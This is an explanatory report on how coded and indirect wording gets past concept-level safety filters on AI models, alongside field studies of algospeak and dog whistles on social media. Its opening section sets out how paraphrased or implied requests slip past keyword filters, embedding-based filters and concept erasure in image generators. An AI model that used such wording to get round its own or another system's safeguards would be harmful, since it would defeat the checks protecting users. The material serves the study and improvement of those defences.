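# Coded and Indirect Requests and the Limits of Concept-Level Safety Filters

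## What concept-level filters check, and how indirect wording affects them

A concept-level filter is meant to block a topic or idea, not only particular words. Social media companies use these filters on posts, and AI developers use them on chatbots and image generators to block subjects such as sexual images, graphic violence and help with weapons. The simplest version is a list of banned words, which people get around by replacing the words they expect it to catch.

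Algospeak is altered or substituted wording that social media users adopt because they expect automated moderation to penalise the plain form. A dog whistle is a related device, an expression with an innocent meaning for most hearers and a second, often hostile one for an in-group. Similarly, a coded request to an AI model uses wording that hides its subject from a filter but not from the model. An indirect request describes, implies or gradually approaches its subject without naming it.

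An AI model decodes coded language through calculations that its developer can record and alter, whereas a platform company has no access to the thinking of the users who decode it. Researchers have therefore tried applying filters to the model's calculations instead of to the words, in the hope that disguised wording that gets past a word filter will still be caught.

### Three ways of hiding a subject

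Suppose a film site wants to block every mention of the ending of *Citizen Kane* (1941), both in what its users write and in what its image generator produces. The film ends by revealing that "Rosebud", the hero's last word, was the name on his childhood sled.

One user respells the word, as in "sl3d". To decode this, a reader has to know the language and recognize that the new spelling looks or sounds like the original word, but doesn't need to know anything about the film.

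Another user writes "umbrella" because the site's regulars have agreed that it means the sled. According to *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026), a study of an online game platform, such code words do not visually resemble the original word and depend on context and shared interpretation. A reader has to know the convention or infer it from the surrounding messages, and a model whose training ended before the regulars agreed on the word has to rely on those messages alone.

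Someone else asks about "the toy the boy is playing with when his mother sends him away". To understand this, the reader has to know the film and infer from a scene in the snow that the toy is the object that burns at the end. Every word has its ordinary meaning, so the reader doesn't have to learn a convention.

*Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) sorts coded language more finely, into 11 mechanisms, based on how a writer hides the meaning and how a reader recovers it. Two annotators labelled 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky, and the study then tested three language models on identifying the coded ones. The table shows recall for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, meaning the share of coded posts it identified, on the mechanisms closest to the Kane examples. The first figure is for a prompt that didn't list the mechanisms, and the second is for a prompt that described all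 11.

| Kind of coding | Mechanism in Firoozfar and colleagues | Posts | Recall, no list | Recall, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered spelling | Changed characters | 151 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Altered spelling | Respelling by sound | 331 | 64.7% | 76.4% |
| Substituted word | Existing word or sign with a new meaning | 128 | 56.2% | 71.1% |
| Substituted word | Alias for a person, firm or product | 29 | 62.1% | 100% |
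| Indirect description | Description or implication | 135 | 65.2% | 76.3% |

The model had the least trouble with changed characters and the most with words given a new meaning. Respelling by sound was about as hard for it as indirect description. The last column probably overstates how well the method works, since Firoozfar and colleagues classified the posts by the same mechanisms that they described to the model. The method also reduced the share of passages GPT-5.4 marked as coded that really were coded, from 79% to 71%. About one coded expression in seven combined two or more mechanisms.

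### Four places for a safeguard

A developer can put a safeguard on the text of a request, on the representations the model computes from it, in the model's weights, or on the output. Suppose a user of the film site types, "Draw the toy young Kane is playing with when his mother sends him away."

A check on the request text can use only the user's words. The keyword filter in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a benchmark for image generators, is typical. It compares each prompt with dictionaries that hold 20 terms for weapons and conflicts, 202 for political figures and 440 for logos. A dictionary containing "sled" and "Rosebud" finds no match in the request about Kane's toy, but blocks a parent's request for a sled on a Christmas card. A general dictionary of spoilers would help little, because spoiler language differs from book to book, as Wan, Misra and colleagues (2019) found in *Fine-Grained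 Spoiler Detection from Large-Scale Review Corpora*.

A language model that checks the request can do better if its training covered the film and it makes the inference. The spoiler detector in *Detecting Spoilers in Movie Reviews with External Movie Knowledge and User Networks* (2023) similarly draws on a film database, which helped it recognise, for instance, that a remark about something the director had done revealed nothing about the plot. But even a perfect reading of the prompt would not establish what the image will show. According to *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025), harmless-looking prompts can produce unsafe images from certain random starting points, and some offensive prompts produce safe images.

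A filter can also check inside the model. A neural network calculates with numbers, so it first converts words into lists of numbers called embeddings. Training makes these lists similar for texts with related meanings. Each layer of the network then computes new lists from the previous ones. These intermediate numbers are called representations, or activations. A probe is a small classifier that can read them while the model runs to detect a concept or a harmful request.

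Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024) built *Latent Guard*, a concept-level filter that uses an image generator's text encoder, which turns text into lists of numbers called embeddings. They added a small layer trained to place a prompt's embedding close to that of a forbidden concept if the prompt contains the concept, and far away if it does not. The filter blocks a prompt if the angle between its embedding and that of any forbidden concept is below a threshold. Half of the test prompts were safe, so guessing would score 50%. A word blacklist was right 80.5% of the time when the unsafe prompts named the concept, and 54.9% when they used a synonym. Latent Guard scored 86.8% and 82.8% on the same two tests.

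Most of that result came from the extra training. Direct comparison of the encoder's own embeddings reached only 55.7% on synonyms, so an embedding can evidently hold a meaning that simple comparison does not detect. The training paired each unsafe sentence with a safe one, such as "a man gets murdered" with "a man gets kissed". When Liu and colleagues left out the safe sentences, the filter separated synonyms from safe prompts only a little better than chance. The filter also depends on how many concepts its list covers. With a tenth of the concepts, accuracy on an outside dataset fell from 79.4% to 54.8%. Such a filter catches the request for Kane's toy if the encoder places it near "sled". If the encoder's training never linked the scene with the object, the prompt ends up near boys, mothers and toys instead, and the filter misses it.

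Image generators offer a later point at which to look. Most are diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise in steps. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, divide the much-studied Stable Diffusion into a text encoder, a denoising network, and an autoencoder that compresses images into a smaller grid of numbers and expands them again. During training, the developer adds random noise *n* to a compressed image. The network Φ has to predict that noise from the noisy version *z*ₜ and the embedded caption *c*, and training reduces the squared error

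‖*n* − Φ(*z*ₜ, *c*)‖².

To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise and takes away a little of the predicted noise at each step. It makes every prediction twice, with the prompt and without it (∅), and exaggerates the difference:

Φ(*z*ₜ, ∅) + α [Φ(*z*ₜ, *c*) − Φ(*z*ₜ, ∅)], with α greater than 1.

This exaggeration, called classifier-free guidance, pulls the noise towards the subject of the prompt. After the last step, the autoencoder expands the result into an image.

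Experiments in the *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* showed that the layout settles early, while the grid still looks like white noise to a human eye. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) use this in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*. At steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50, their method compares the network's activations with and without the prompt, and stops the run if a simple classifier scores the difference as risky. They trained the classifier on ordinary examples of the concept and on harmless prompts, but not on evasive prompts. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, with every method set to wrongly flag 5% of harmless prompts, a text classifier caught 25% of unsafe prompts, Latent Guard 40% and the new method 95%, averaged over collections of nudity and violence prompts. On the film site, such a check might detect a sled taking shape even if the prompt had no word for one,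 but it would detect only the sled, not the ending the site wanted to block.

A safeguard can be built into a model's weights, the numbers that training sets and that stay the same from one request to the next. The developer changes the weights in advance, using chosen examples, and hopes the change carries over to untested wordings. The safeguard does not observe the requests themselves. In image generators, this approach is called concept erasure, which means editing a trained model so that it no longer produces a chosen concept. Concept erasure is a form of representation-level suppression, which covers any change to weights or activations that keeps a model from acting on a concept.

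For Kim and Qi, the goal of erasure is that a model given a prompt that includes the unwanted concept should not produce an image typical of it. The request about Kane's toy includes the sled only by implication. If the edit has removed the model's ability to draw that sled, the wording makes no difference. If it has only redirected the phrase "Kane's sled" to some other toy, a description that doesn't use the phrase may still produce the sled. Suppressing text embeddings while the model runs has a similar gap. *InGuard* (2026) adds a detector that works during denoising, because risky content may survive the suppression in subtle or implicit forms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, says that removing capabilities from a model would make it substantially safer, but that developers have so far struggled to do this robustly. It describes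 monitors on internal computations as efficient but not yet reliable.

An output check examines the finished text or image, however the request was worded. The film site's checker receives a picture of a wooden sled in the snow, which is unobjectionable by itself and spoils the film only when seen with the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in an earlier safeguard for Anthropic's chatbots, where a classifier that received only the outputs could miss coded language and metaphors that made sense alongside the input. The rate at which hired testers found serious weaknesses fell by about half, from 0.019 to 0.009 per thousand attempts, when a single classifier received both the input and the output.

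Text can also reveal a subject that it never names. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), language models wrote stories after being told not to reveal or hint at a certain word. A guesser choosing between two options then picked correctly 78% of the time from stories by Claude Opus 4.6, but only 42% of the time, below chance, from stories by GPT-5.4.

Commercial systems combine several checks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a set-up in which a language model screens the request, and a second model checks all text and images going into the generator and then the finished picture. OpenAI tested this set-up on prompts it had designed to provoke forbidden images. With one of the two new generators, 77.0% of the prompts led to a safe image, the checks blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% produced a forbidden image that the user would have seen. The published results do not separate plain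 prompts from indirect ones, so they do not show which kind produced the forbidden images.

### False positives and AUROC

The parent with the Christmas card is a false positive. A detector's false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it wrongly flags, and small rates add up when almost all traffic is harmless. If 100 requests in a million are harmful, a detector with a 5% rate flags about 50,000 harmless ones, and even if it also catches all 100 harmful ones, only one flagged request in 500 deserves it. The earlier Anthropic safeguard refused 0.38% of real traffic, which Cunningham and colleagues considered enough to limit its use. Their new one flags 0.05%. (Both figures include any requests that the system was right to stop, so they are not pure false-positive rates.)

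Most detectors give each input a score and let the operator choose the threshold for blocking. AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, is the chance that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose a detector gives three harmful requests scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four harmless ones 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The 0.9 is higher than all four harmless scores, and the 0.7 and 0.4 are each higher than three. The harmful request therefore scores higher in 10 of the 12 possible pairs, for an AUROC of 0.83. A threshold of 0.5 catches two of the three harmful requests and flags one of the four harmless ones. Avoiding false positives requires a threshold above 0.8, which catches only one harmful request.

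A detector with a high AUROC can still perform badly when few false positives are allowed. If one harmless request in 100 scores above every harmful one and the other 99 score below them all, the AUROC is 0.99, but any threshold that catches a harmful request also flags at least 1% of the harmless ones. That 1% is twenty times the rate at which Anthropic's newer system flags traffic. Li and colleagues note that good separation does not determine how many harmless requests a detector will reject, and they set their working threshold on 200 harmless prompts not used in fitting.

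### Does the meaning have to pass through the model?

An image model that fulfils a coded request must have recovered its meaning somewhere between input and output, or it would have drawn what the words literally describe. The meaning is therefore present in the model's activations even when the wording gets past a word list, so a safeguard that acts on those activations ought to stop the request however the user phrased it. Experiments are needed to test whether such safeguards stop requests that text filters miss.

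The example of Kane's sled suggests why a concept-level filter might miss an indirect request. The model has to infer enough to draw the right object, but it need not represent that object as the ending of a film. The meaning may form only after the point the filter checks, or take a form that a detector fitted on plainly worded examples misses. A fair test has to compare plain and coded requests at the same false-positive rate, because a filter that blocked every picture of a toy would also block the sled.

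## Field studies of algospeak on social media

People were respelling words online long before anyone called it algospeak. Users of early bulletin boards replaced letters with numbers, partly to mock newcomers, and Chinese internet users developed many euphemisms for censored political subjects. The word "algospeak", a blend of "algorithm" and "speak", became widely known in 2022, when Taylor Lorenz wrote about it in *The Washington Post*. Many of the examples came from TikTok, where people write "unalive" for "kill".

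Outside researchers have a harder time establishing whether TikTok penalises the ordinary word, because they can read the posts and talk to the people who write them but cannot see the filter. They therefore know much more about what users do, and why, than about what the platforms block.

### Interviews with TikTok creators

For *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok*, Klug, Steen and Yurechko (2023) interviewed 19 creators in June and July 2022. They had compiled 70 known algospeak terms, searched TikTok for videos that used them, and written to 198 of the people who posted those videos. The interviewees were 19 to 32 years old, lived in the United States, Britain or Canada, and had between 14,000 and 554,000 followers.

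Most of the creators had received notices from TikTok for violations such as harassment, dangerous acts or nudity, but they said the videos were harmless. One creator made educational videos about sexual assault, and TikTok took one down as harassment after the word "harassment" appeared in it. The material stayed up when the creator altered the word. Others complained that moderation was random, or that it let hateful posts through while removing replies to them.

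A second motive was fear of shadowbanning, in which a platform limits how many people see a post without telling its author. One creator uploaded a video about LGBTQ+ issues 11 times and believed that TikTok had shadowbanned the first ten uploads. The eleventh, which contained a lot of algospeak, reached other users' feeds. This is weak evidence that the wording made the difference, because a video's reach can vary for many reasons. Three interviewees, one of whom called algospeak a "hyper-paranoid kind of language", doubted that TikTok shadowbans anyone and thought that some creators were blaming shadowbanning for videos that hadn't found an audience.

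The creators mostly altered written text, because they thought TikTok's system mainly checked captions, hashtags and on-screen text. Those who suspected that it also analyzed audio whispered risky words or spoke substitutes aloud. Some switched to emojis or gestures, which they thought were harder for a machine to interpret. Klug and colleagues therefore define algospeak more broadly than usual, as any change to text, images or sound that users make in response to algorithmic interference.

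Several creators noticed that a respelling stopped working after a while, and some found that new words worked better than words with changed characters. Their impression agrees with the test by Firoozfar and colleagues, in which GPT-5.4 recognised words with changed characters more often than existing words with a new meaning. However, the creators were comparing their own successes and failures without knowing what TikTok had detected.

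Many of the interviewees were discussing subjects that TikTok's published rules allow, including sex education, race, sexuality and books. This shows that people use algospeak for harmless subjects, but not how often, because the researchers excluded videos with graphic nudity, violence, crime or extremism when they looked for participants. They did this to protect themselves and the interviewees. They also approached only people who already used algospeak, so the interviews cannot show how common it is.

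Several creators found algospeak a burden. One, a sex educator, complained of spending more time dodging the moderation system than making genuine and helpful videos.

### Counting altered words in Chinese film recaps

Zhao (2026), in *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, measured algospeak in 200,913 Chinese videos that retell film plots. The videos came from 96 YouTube channels, 73 of which also operated on Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, and usually had far more followers there. Film recaps are well suited to this measurement because they have a lot of captioned narration, and creators often alter a word in the caption but not in the speech. The plots also contain plenty of violence and sex.

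Software first extracted the captions from the video frames. Zhao then fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to find places where Latin letters had replaced Chinese characters without linguistic need. In a recap of *The Hobbit*, for example, the creator had replaced the second character of the word for "elf" with the letter L. Zhao checked the model's suggestions by hand, consulting the full caption or the video in doubtful cases. The resulting dictionary contained 2,067 altered terms.

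About 80% of the channels used at least one of these terms, but only 15% of the videos did. Zhao's figures add up to about 90,000 altered words out of 3.3 million occurrences of the dictionary's words, altered or not, or 2.7%. Creators altered words about killing most often, at 5.5%. The rate also varied by channel, with about 30% of channels altering more than a tenth of the dictionary's words they used.

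These figures are a lower bound for the videos in the sample. The study did not count words that creators split up, left out, or replaced with emojis or euphemisms. Its dictionary also excluded some very short abbreviations that could stand for several words. Zhao preferred missing real cases to including doubtful ones. However, the figures may be too high for Chinese social media as a whole, since pet videos and comedy clips have fewer captions and mention murder less often.

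Zhao found that creators altered words less often in videos that interrupt the plot to promote a product, as when the narrator of a car chase starts recommending a marketplace for used cars. Zhao had expected creators to choose their words more carefully when a video earned them money this way. The finding comes from a regression on 142,036 videos from 70 channels, with a separate baseline for each channel and adjustments for caption length, followers and likes. The alteration rate was 1.26 percentage points lower in videos with an embedded advertisement (standard error 0.37), and 3.11 points lower for the 189 words that creators altered most often. Followers and likes made no significant difference.

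The table breaks this down by subject. The last two columns compare videos with advertisements to videos without them that the same channels posted on the same day.

| Subject of the word | Altered, all videos | Altered, videos with ads | Altered, same-day videos without ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | 5.5% | 3.6% | 6.5% |
| Poison and drugs | 4.3% | 2.6% | 5.4% |
| Weapons | 3.5% | 2.4% | 5.8% |
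| Police | 3.2% | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Blood | 2.4% | 3.4% | 2.9% |
| "Most", "first" and similar | 1.8% | 3.0% | 2.2% |

China's advertising law may explain the last row. It prohibits absolute claims such as "the best", so a creator who is selling something has a reason to disguise superlatives. It is unclear why the same creators were less likely to disguise words about killing and weapons. Only 498 videos had advertisements, and a further analysis found no significant change in a channel's habits after its first advertisement. The result is therefore an association, and gives little reason to think that taking on advertisers changes how a creator writes.

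### Beliefs about the rules

A dictionary of altered words records what creators think is risky. Zhao compared it with two commercial tools, Cizhua and Check51, that creators use to check text before posting. In a 5% sample of the captions, at least one of the tools flagged 61 of the 171 words that creators had altered. The tools also flagged thousands of words that creators had left unaltered. The tools' makers have an incentive to exaggerate the danger, so the tools are a poor guide to the real rules.

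Creators can apply a rule beyond its purpose, as they did with the word "first". The advertising law restricts the word as a boast about a product, and Cizhua's own explanation exempts phrases such as "first day", but creators also disguised it when they were only recounting a plot.

Douyin has tried to correct such beliefs. In 2022 it published language instructions for merchants, including examples of algospeak that it discouraged, and in 2025 it issued a glossary for e-commerce creators. One of its vice presidents said that the restrictions did not apply to ordinary users and that a well-known substitute for "money" had arisen from rumours. The company has also claimed that it can moderate sensitive words even when users alter them. If these statements are true, much of the altering in film recaps is pointless, because the plain word is allowed or the altered one offers no protection.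 Zhao attributes creators' continued use of altered words to a lack of trust. They have seen others punished and their own view counts fluctuate without explanation, and nobody outside the company can check its assurances.

The dictionary contains hardly any altered names of political leaders and few terms for sexual minorities. Zhao suspects that creators avoid these subjects altogether because the risk is too great. If so, counting altered words misses the strongest effect of moderation.

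Western platforms face similar distrust. BBC News' *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025) described a widespread belief that social media companies keep a secret list of forbidden words, and noted that the resulting behaviour shapes the algorithms whether or not the belief is correct. In 2023, Instagram updated its Account Status tools, which was supposed to give an answer to users who suspected a shadowban. Creators interviewed for a study described in LSE's *Instagram's Account Status tools criticised as opaque, ineffective and discriminatory by creators* (2026) dismissed the update as "performative transparency".

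In May 2026, Verasight asked 504 American adults how strict TikTok's rules and social norms were about what people can say or do. The answers, reported in *Among TikTok users, many call its rules moderately strict* (2026), imply that about a fifth of the app's users found them very or extremely strict and a quarter found them not strict at all.

### How many people use algospeak

The most direct figures come from TELUS International's *Survey* (2022), which polled 1,000 Americans on 11 August 2022. Of these, 51% had seen algospeak and 30% had used it. Among those aged 18 to 24, 72% had seen it and 41% had used it. More than a fifth of respondents said they noticed an immediate increase in algospeak when a polarising event occurred.

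TELUS International sells content moderation services, so it benefits if the problem looks large. It also defined algospeak broadly enough to include slang and emojis, which people may use without wanting to evade anything. In *Dodging the algorithm*, a student columnist for The DePaulia describes using algospeak in everyday life without noticing. The 30% is the share of people who recall ever using such language, so the share of posts containing it could be much smaller. Similarly, most of the film channels altered words, but most of their videos contained no altered words.

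### Eating-disorder communities on Instagram

In early 2012, press reports drew attention to online communities that encourage eating disorders, and by May Instagram, Tumblr and Pinterest had announced plans to limit such content. Instagram blocked searches for several hashtags and put warnings on others. In *#thyghgapp*, Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016) studied 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 to see how these communities responded.

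Instagram users respelled the restricted tags, and the respellings became more complex over time. Communities that used the respelled tags showed 15–30% more participation and support for disordered eating. Their posts also referred to self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than those of the wider eating-disorder community, according to Georgia Tech's press release on the study, *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016). Its full headline adds that banning words "makes it worse".

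The study's design cannot establish that the restrictions increased engagement. That would require a similar community that Instagram had left alone, or some other way to estimate what would have happened without the restrictions. Instagram was growing quickly in those years, which could have increased activity under any tag. The people who learned a new spelling were probably also among the most committed members. If so, their posts would have been more extreme and more popular within the group even if the restrictions had changed no one's behaviour. The data do show that the communities survived the restrictions and continued under altered names.

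Another explanation for the respellings is that members enjoyed having their own way of writing. In *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) examined more than two million Instagram posts from the same kind of community. Variant spellings became more frequent over time and moved further from the original words. Newcomers drove the change, and posts with more heavily altered spellings received more likes. The researchers note that distinctive language helps a community build solidarity and set itself apart from outsiders. A ban may have started the respelling, but a tag that already gets past the filter needs no further alteration, so members may have made the later changes more to belong than to evade the filter.

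These communities also predate the bans. *Thigh gaps and filtered snaps* (2026) traces them to websites and discussion forums in the 1990s, so coded tags alone do not explain their survival. *Blurring the Boundaries* (2026) describes today's material as more diffuse, with fitness images, calorie counts and trends that invite users to compare their bodies. Much of this material needs no code words, so a filter that looks for forbidden tags would miss it.

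### The cycle of blocking and coinage

People often describe algospeak as a cycle in which a platform blocks a word, users invent a replacement, the replacement spreads, and the platform blocks that too. The evidence is much stronger for some of these steps than for others.

Instagram's first restrictions were public, but TikTok users mostly infer a block from a removed video or a low view count. Kendra Calhoun, an anthropologist who studies language on TikTok, told Yates (*How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed*, 2024) that there are no public statistics on the app's moderation practices.

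Researchers have documented the invention of new words better than any other step, because they can count the variants in posts. Chancellor told the Daily Dot that Instagram users spread new tags by posting them with the old ones, so that anyone who followed an old tag would learn the new one. Calhoun describes a phrase that came from TikTok's text-to-speech feature, which read "le$bean", a disguised form of "lesbian", as "le dollar bean". A lesbian couple's video made the phrase popular, and others adopted it as a name for themselves. Many such coinages soon fade, but a few move to other platforms or into offline speech.

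There is less evidence for renewed blocking. The TikTok creators believed that the system learned their substitutes, and one estimated that algospeak still worked 90% of the time, but they were guessing from what happened to their own videos. The researchers found a more direct sign while searching TikTok for interviewees. Three of their 70 terms returned no videos, only a reminder of the rules or the number of a crisis line. TikTok had evidently connected those three terms with their real subjects, but a single search cannot show when it did so or whether users then switched to other terms.

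None of these studies followed a single word through the whole cycle. Zhao found no abrupt or consistent change in alteration rates from month to month, but most of the YouTube channels dated only from 2024, so there was little time for such a change to appear. The need for replacements to remain understandable also limits the cycle. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) found that heavier alteration made terms harder to detect and to understand, though it tested language models, not people.

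### Harmful content and wrongly blocked speech

The Instagram communities provide the strongest argument for treating algospeak as a danger. After Instagram blocked the usual search, people could still use a respelled tag to find posts that encouraged disordered eating, and those posts were more likely to mention self-harm. The same technique can disguise harassment. On this view, a platform that ignores altered words enforces its rules only against people who don't know them.

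The opposing argument starts from the filter's errors. Automated systems remove more than 100 million TikTok videos each quarter, according to *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (Ungless, Markl and Ross, 2024). If 1% of those removals were mistaken, TikTok would wrongly delete more than a million videos a quarter. People who discuss sex, race or suicide for good reasons are especially exposed to such errors because they use many of the same words as people who break the rules. *Sex Educators Are Self-Censoring Online to Avoid Content Bans. Does it Work?* (2026) opens with an Instagram video about painful sex in which a sexual health company spelled "sex" without the vowel. If the company had used the normal spelling, the advice might never have reached its viewers.

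Calhoun found that people of all backgrounds alter their language on TikTok, but that those who expressed the most fear of suppression were mainly from marginalised groups. Their fear has some basis, since in 2019 the news site Netzpolitik published leaked documents showing that TikTok's moderators were deliberately suppressing content featuring disabled people.

Ungless and colleagues surveyed 627 British users who had posted on TikTok. About 13% said the platform had removed something they posted, and 14% believed it had suppressed their content. Disabled respondents reported both more often, even among people who had posted on contentious subjects. Black respondents reported removals about as often as white respondents (11% versus 12%), but were more likely to believe TikTok had suppressed their posts (20% versus 12.5%).

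Minority respondents did not consistently report more censorship. Removals were nearly twice as common among bisexual respondents as among straight ones (22% and 11.5%), apparently because they posted more on contentious subjects, but gay respondents reported the fewest, at 4.5%. The statistical model also associated being a straight man with more reports of removal. Many of these groups were small, with 44 gay respondents and 45 Black ones. Identity also explained little of the variation (R² was 0.05 for removal and 0.06 for suppression).

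A survey like this cannot establish whether the removals were mistakes. Respondents also cannot observe suppression directly. Among those who gave a reason outside the survey's list of topics, about a third were often unsure why it had happened. An earlier survey by Haimson and colleagues, which Ungless and colleagues discuss, asked what the removed posts had contained. Black and transgender users described losing posts that followed the rules, whereas the posts that conservative users lost had often broken rules on hate speech or misinformation. Both groups could feel unfairly treated, but their accounts suggest that the filter was wrong more often about posts by Black and transgender users.

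The two arguments rest on samples that hardly overlap. Chancellor and colleagues chose a community because it promoted eating disorders, while Klug and colleagues excluded graphic and extremist videos before recruiting anyone. Neither sample can show whether most algospeak is harmful or harmless. To find out, researchers would need to take a random sample of coded posts and judge whether each would have broken the rules in plain words.

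The obvious response to evasion is for a platform to add each new spelling to its list of blocked words. This blocks posts from everyone who uses the spelling, including sex educators who adopted it after their posts were wrongly removed. It also gives both educators and people who post harmful content a reason to invent another spelling. A filter that recognised the subject could block only the harmful posts if it could use context to tell them from educational ones.

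The Georgia Tech researchers proposed a different response to eating-disorder tags. Instagram could leave the tags searchable, show anyone who selected one links to organisations that offer help, and suggest terms related to recovery instead of similar tags. Users would then have less reason to invent new spellings, and people searching for the old ones would still be offered help.

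## Dog whistles and coded words as tests of automated detectors

Posts with no odd spellings or unusual words are the hardest for a filter that recognises subjects from context, and dog whistles are often like this. In his 2003 State of the Union address, George W. Bush spoke of the "wonder-working power" in the goodness and faith of the American people. Most listeners heard ordinary political praise, but among fundamentalist Christians the phrase refers to the power of Christ. Saul (2018), in *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language*, explains that Bush needed votes from both fundamentalists and people whom fundamentalism made nervous, and the phrase let him appeal to the first group without alarming the second.

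### How a dog whistle carries two meanings

Saul calls Bush's phrase an overt dog whistle, because its intended audience recognised it. A covert dog whistle influences people who do not notice it. Her best-known example is a 1988 television advertisement for Bush's father, George H. W. Bush. It attacked his opponent, Michael Dukakis, over a prison furlough programme by telling the story of Willie Horton, who had raped a woman and stabbed a man while on furlough. The advertisement never mentioned race, but it showed a photograph of Horton, who is Black. The political scientist Tali Mendelberg, whom Saul cites, found that greater exposure to the advertisement made racially resentful voters more likely to favour Bush. The link weakened after Jesse Jackson publicly called the advertisement racist.

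Adding the words "inner city" to a survey question can have a similar effect. In an experiment that Saul describes, researchers asked some Americans whether they would rather spend money on prisons for "violent criminals" or on antipoverty programmes, and asked others, chosen at random, the same question about "violent inner city criminals". Racial attitudes strongly influenced answers to the "inner city" version but had no relationship to answers to the other.

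Saul argues that a covert dog whistle brings listeners' existing attitudes to bear on a question where they would otherwise have played no part. It does not convey any particular statement, and the speaker need not intend the effect. Reporters who replayed the Horton advertisement in stories about crime and negative campaigning spread its effect, probably without meaning to. Covert dog whistles are awkward for a detector because the effect of a phrase like "inner city" depends on the attitudes listeners already hold, whereas software can look for a second meaning behind "wonder-working power".

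In *Signaling without Saying*, the linguists Robert Henderson and Elin McCready use game theory to model dog whistles as a form of social meaning, the kind of information that an accent gives about a speaker. The speaker sends a message and also covertly signals a persona, the sort of person they are. Outsiders receive only the message. McCready (2020), in *dogwhistles. ideology and trust*, separates "identifying" dog whistles, which only signal the persona, from "enriching" ones, which also add to the message. Hearers can recover the addition only if they recognise the persona. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "cosmopolitan", which means "worldly" to most people but "Jewish" to listeners who recognise the speaker as an antisemite.

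Henderson and McCready reject the view that dog whistles are standard implicatures, meaning hints that a listener works out from the literal content of an utterance. Saul thinks implicature explains some overt dog whistles reasonably well. The disagreement affects what input a detector would need. If the second meaning depends on the speaker's persona, the sentence alone may not be enough, and the detector would also need data on who posted it, where, and what else they had written.

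The innocent meaning protects the speaker, who can claim to have intended nothing else. Fus Holmedal (2026) argues that this plausible deniability helps manipulative speech spread and makes it seem more acceptable. In *Dog Whistles, Covertly Coded Speech, and the Practices that Enable Them*, Quaranto says that much of the public argument over phrases such as "law and order" is about what the speaker intended. A platform that removes a post for a dog whistle has to take a side in that argument, which it rarely has to do when it removes one for a slur.

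Algospeak is meant to get past machines, and its users usually want every human reader to understand them. Someone who uses a dog whistle wants many human readers to miss the second meaning too. The two overlap online. For example, Mendelsohn and colleagues mention substitutes for slurs that white supremacists on the forum 4chan invented to evade moderation, which many outsiders would not recognise.

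A model that has not learned a group's coded words can take them literally, as a human outsider probably would. *ToxiFrench* (2025), a study of toxic posts in French, includes a post that mentions a nationality some online groups use sarcastically for people of North African or Middle Eastern descent. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, took the word literally and explained the post as a comparison of prices.

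### The 2023 glossary and GPT-3

Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled the first large glossary of dog whistles, with 340 English entries and more than 1,000 variant forms, mostly from the United States. Each entry gives the hidden meaning, the persona, a real example, and whether the expression is used in formal politics or informal online talk.

They then tested whether GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, knew the hidden meanings. They asked it about 480 terms and variants, using 12 prompts for each. Some prompts defined "dog whistle", and some hinted at a hidden meaning by asking what the term "secretly" meant. Mendelsohn read all 5,760 answers. The table shows how often they contained the right meaning.

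| | No hint | With hint |
|---|---|---|
| No definition | 8.5% | 29.6% |
| With definition | 43.7% | 54.3% |

At least one prompt produced the right meaning for 80.3% of the dog whistles. GPT-3 had therefore learned many of the meanings, but it often failed to produce them unless the prompt indicated what to look for. A filter screening ordinary posts has a harder task than GPT-3 had in this test, because nobody has picked out the suspicious word beforehand.

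GPT-3 was right in 56.0% of its answers about formal political expressions and 29.4% of those about informal ones. The gap was wider when the researchers asked it to list dog whistles without naming any. It produced 69.4% of the formal entries in the glossary and 12.9% of the informal ones. Mendelsohn and colleagues suspect that the model may have memorised articles and posts that exposed particular expressions, which would mean it did best on dog whistles that were already less secret.

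A dog whistle can stop being useful once outsiders recognise it. *The utility of (political) dogwhistles* describes an idealised life cycle whose phases depend partly on how much users expect to gain and how well they can deny the second meaning. Mendelsohn and colleagues found an example in the Congressional Record. In 1988 the members of Congress who mentioned Willie Horton were extremely conservative on average, but soon after critics called the advertisement about him racist, those who mentioned him were more liberal.

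A further test used Perspective API, Google's widely used tool for scoring toxic language. The researchers took 237 templates for hateful sentences and filled the blank in each with a group's ordinary name, a slur or a dog whistle, which gave 7,665 sentences. On average, Perspective API rated the versions with dog whistles as less toxic than the others. The rest of each sentence was unchanged, so the scores evidently depended heavily on whether the tool recognised the target. It even gave slurs lower scores on average than ordinary group names, perhaps because it didn't recognise some of them as referring to people.

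### Telling coded uses from innocent ones

A glossary lists words that can be dog whistles, but a moderator can't use it to determine whether a word is one in a particular post. In *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024) searched for the glossary's terms in speeches from the US Congress and comments from 45 controversial Reddit forums. They found about 7.1 million passages, but the search didn't identify which were coded.

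They first tested four language models on 100 sentences: 50 with a dog whistle, 25 that used a glossary word innocently and 25 with no glossary word. The models had to say whether a dog whistle was present, identify it and define it. For comparison, 62 crowdworkers did the same task, choosing the term and its definition from lists of options. The table gives accuracy for the crowdworkers and the two strongest models.

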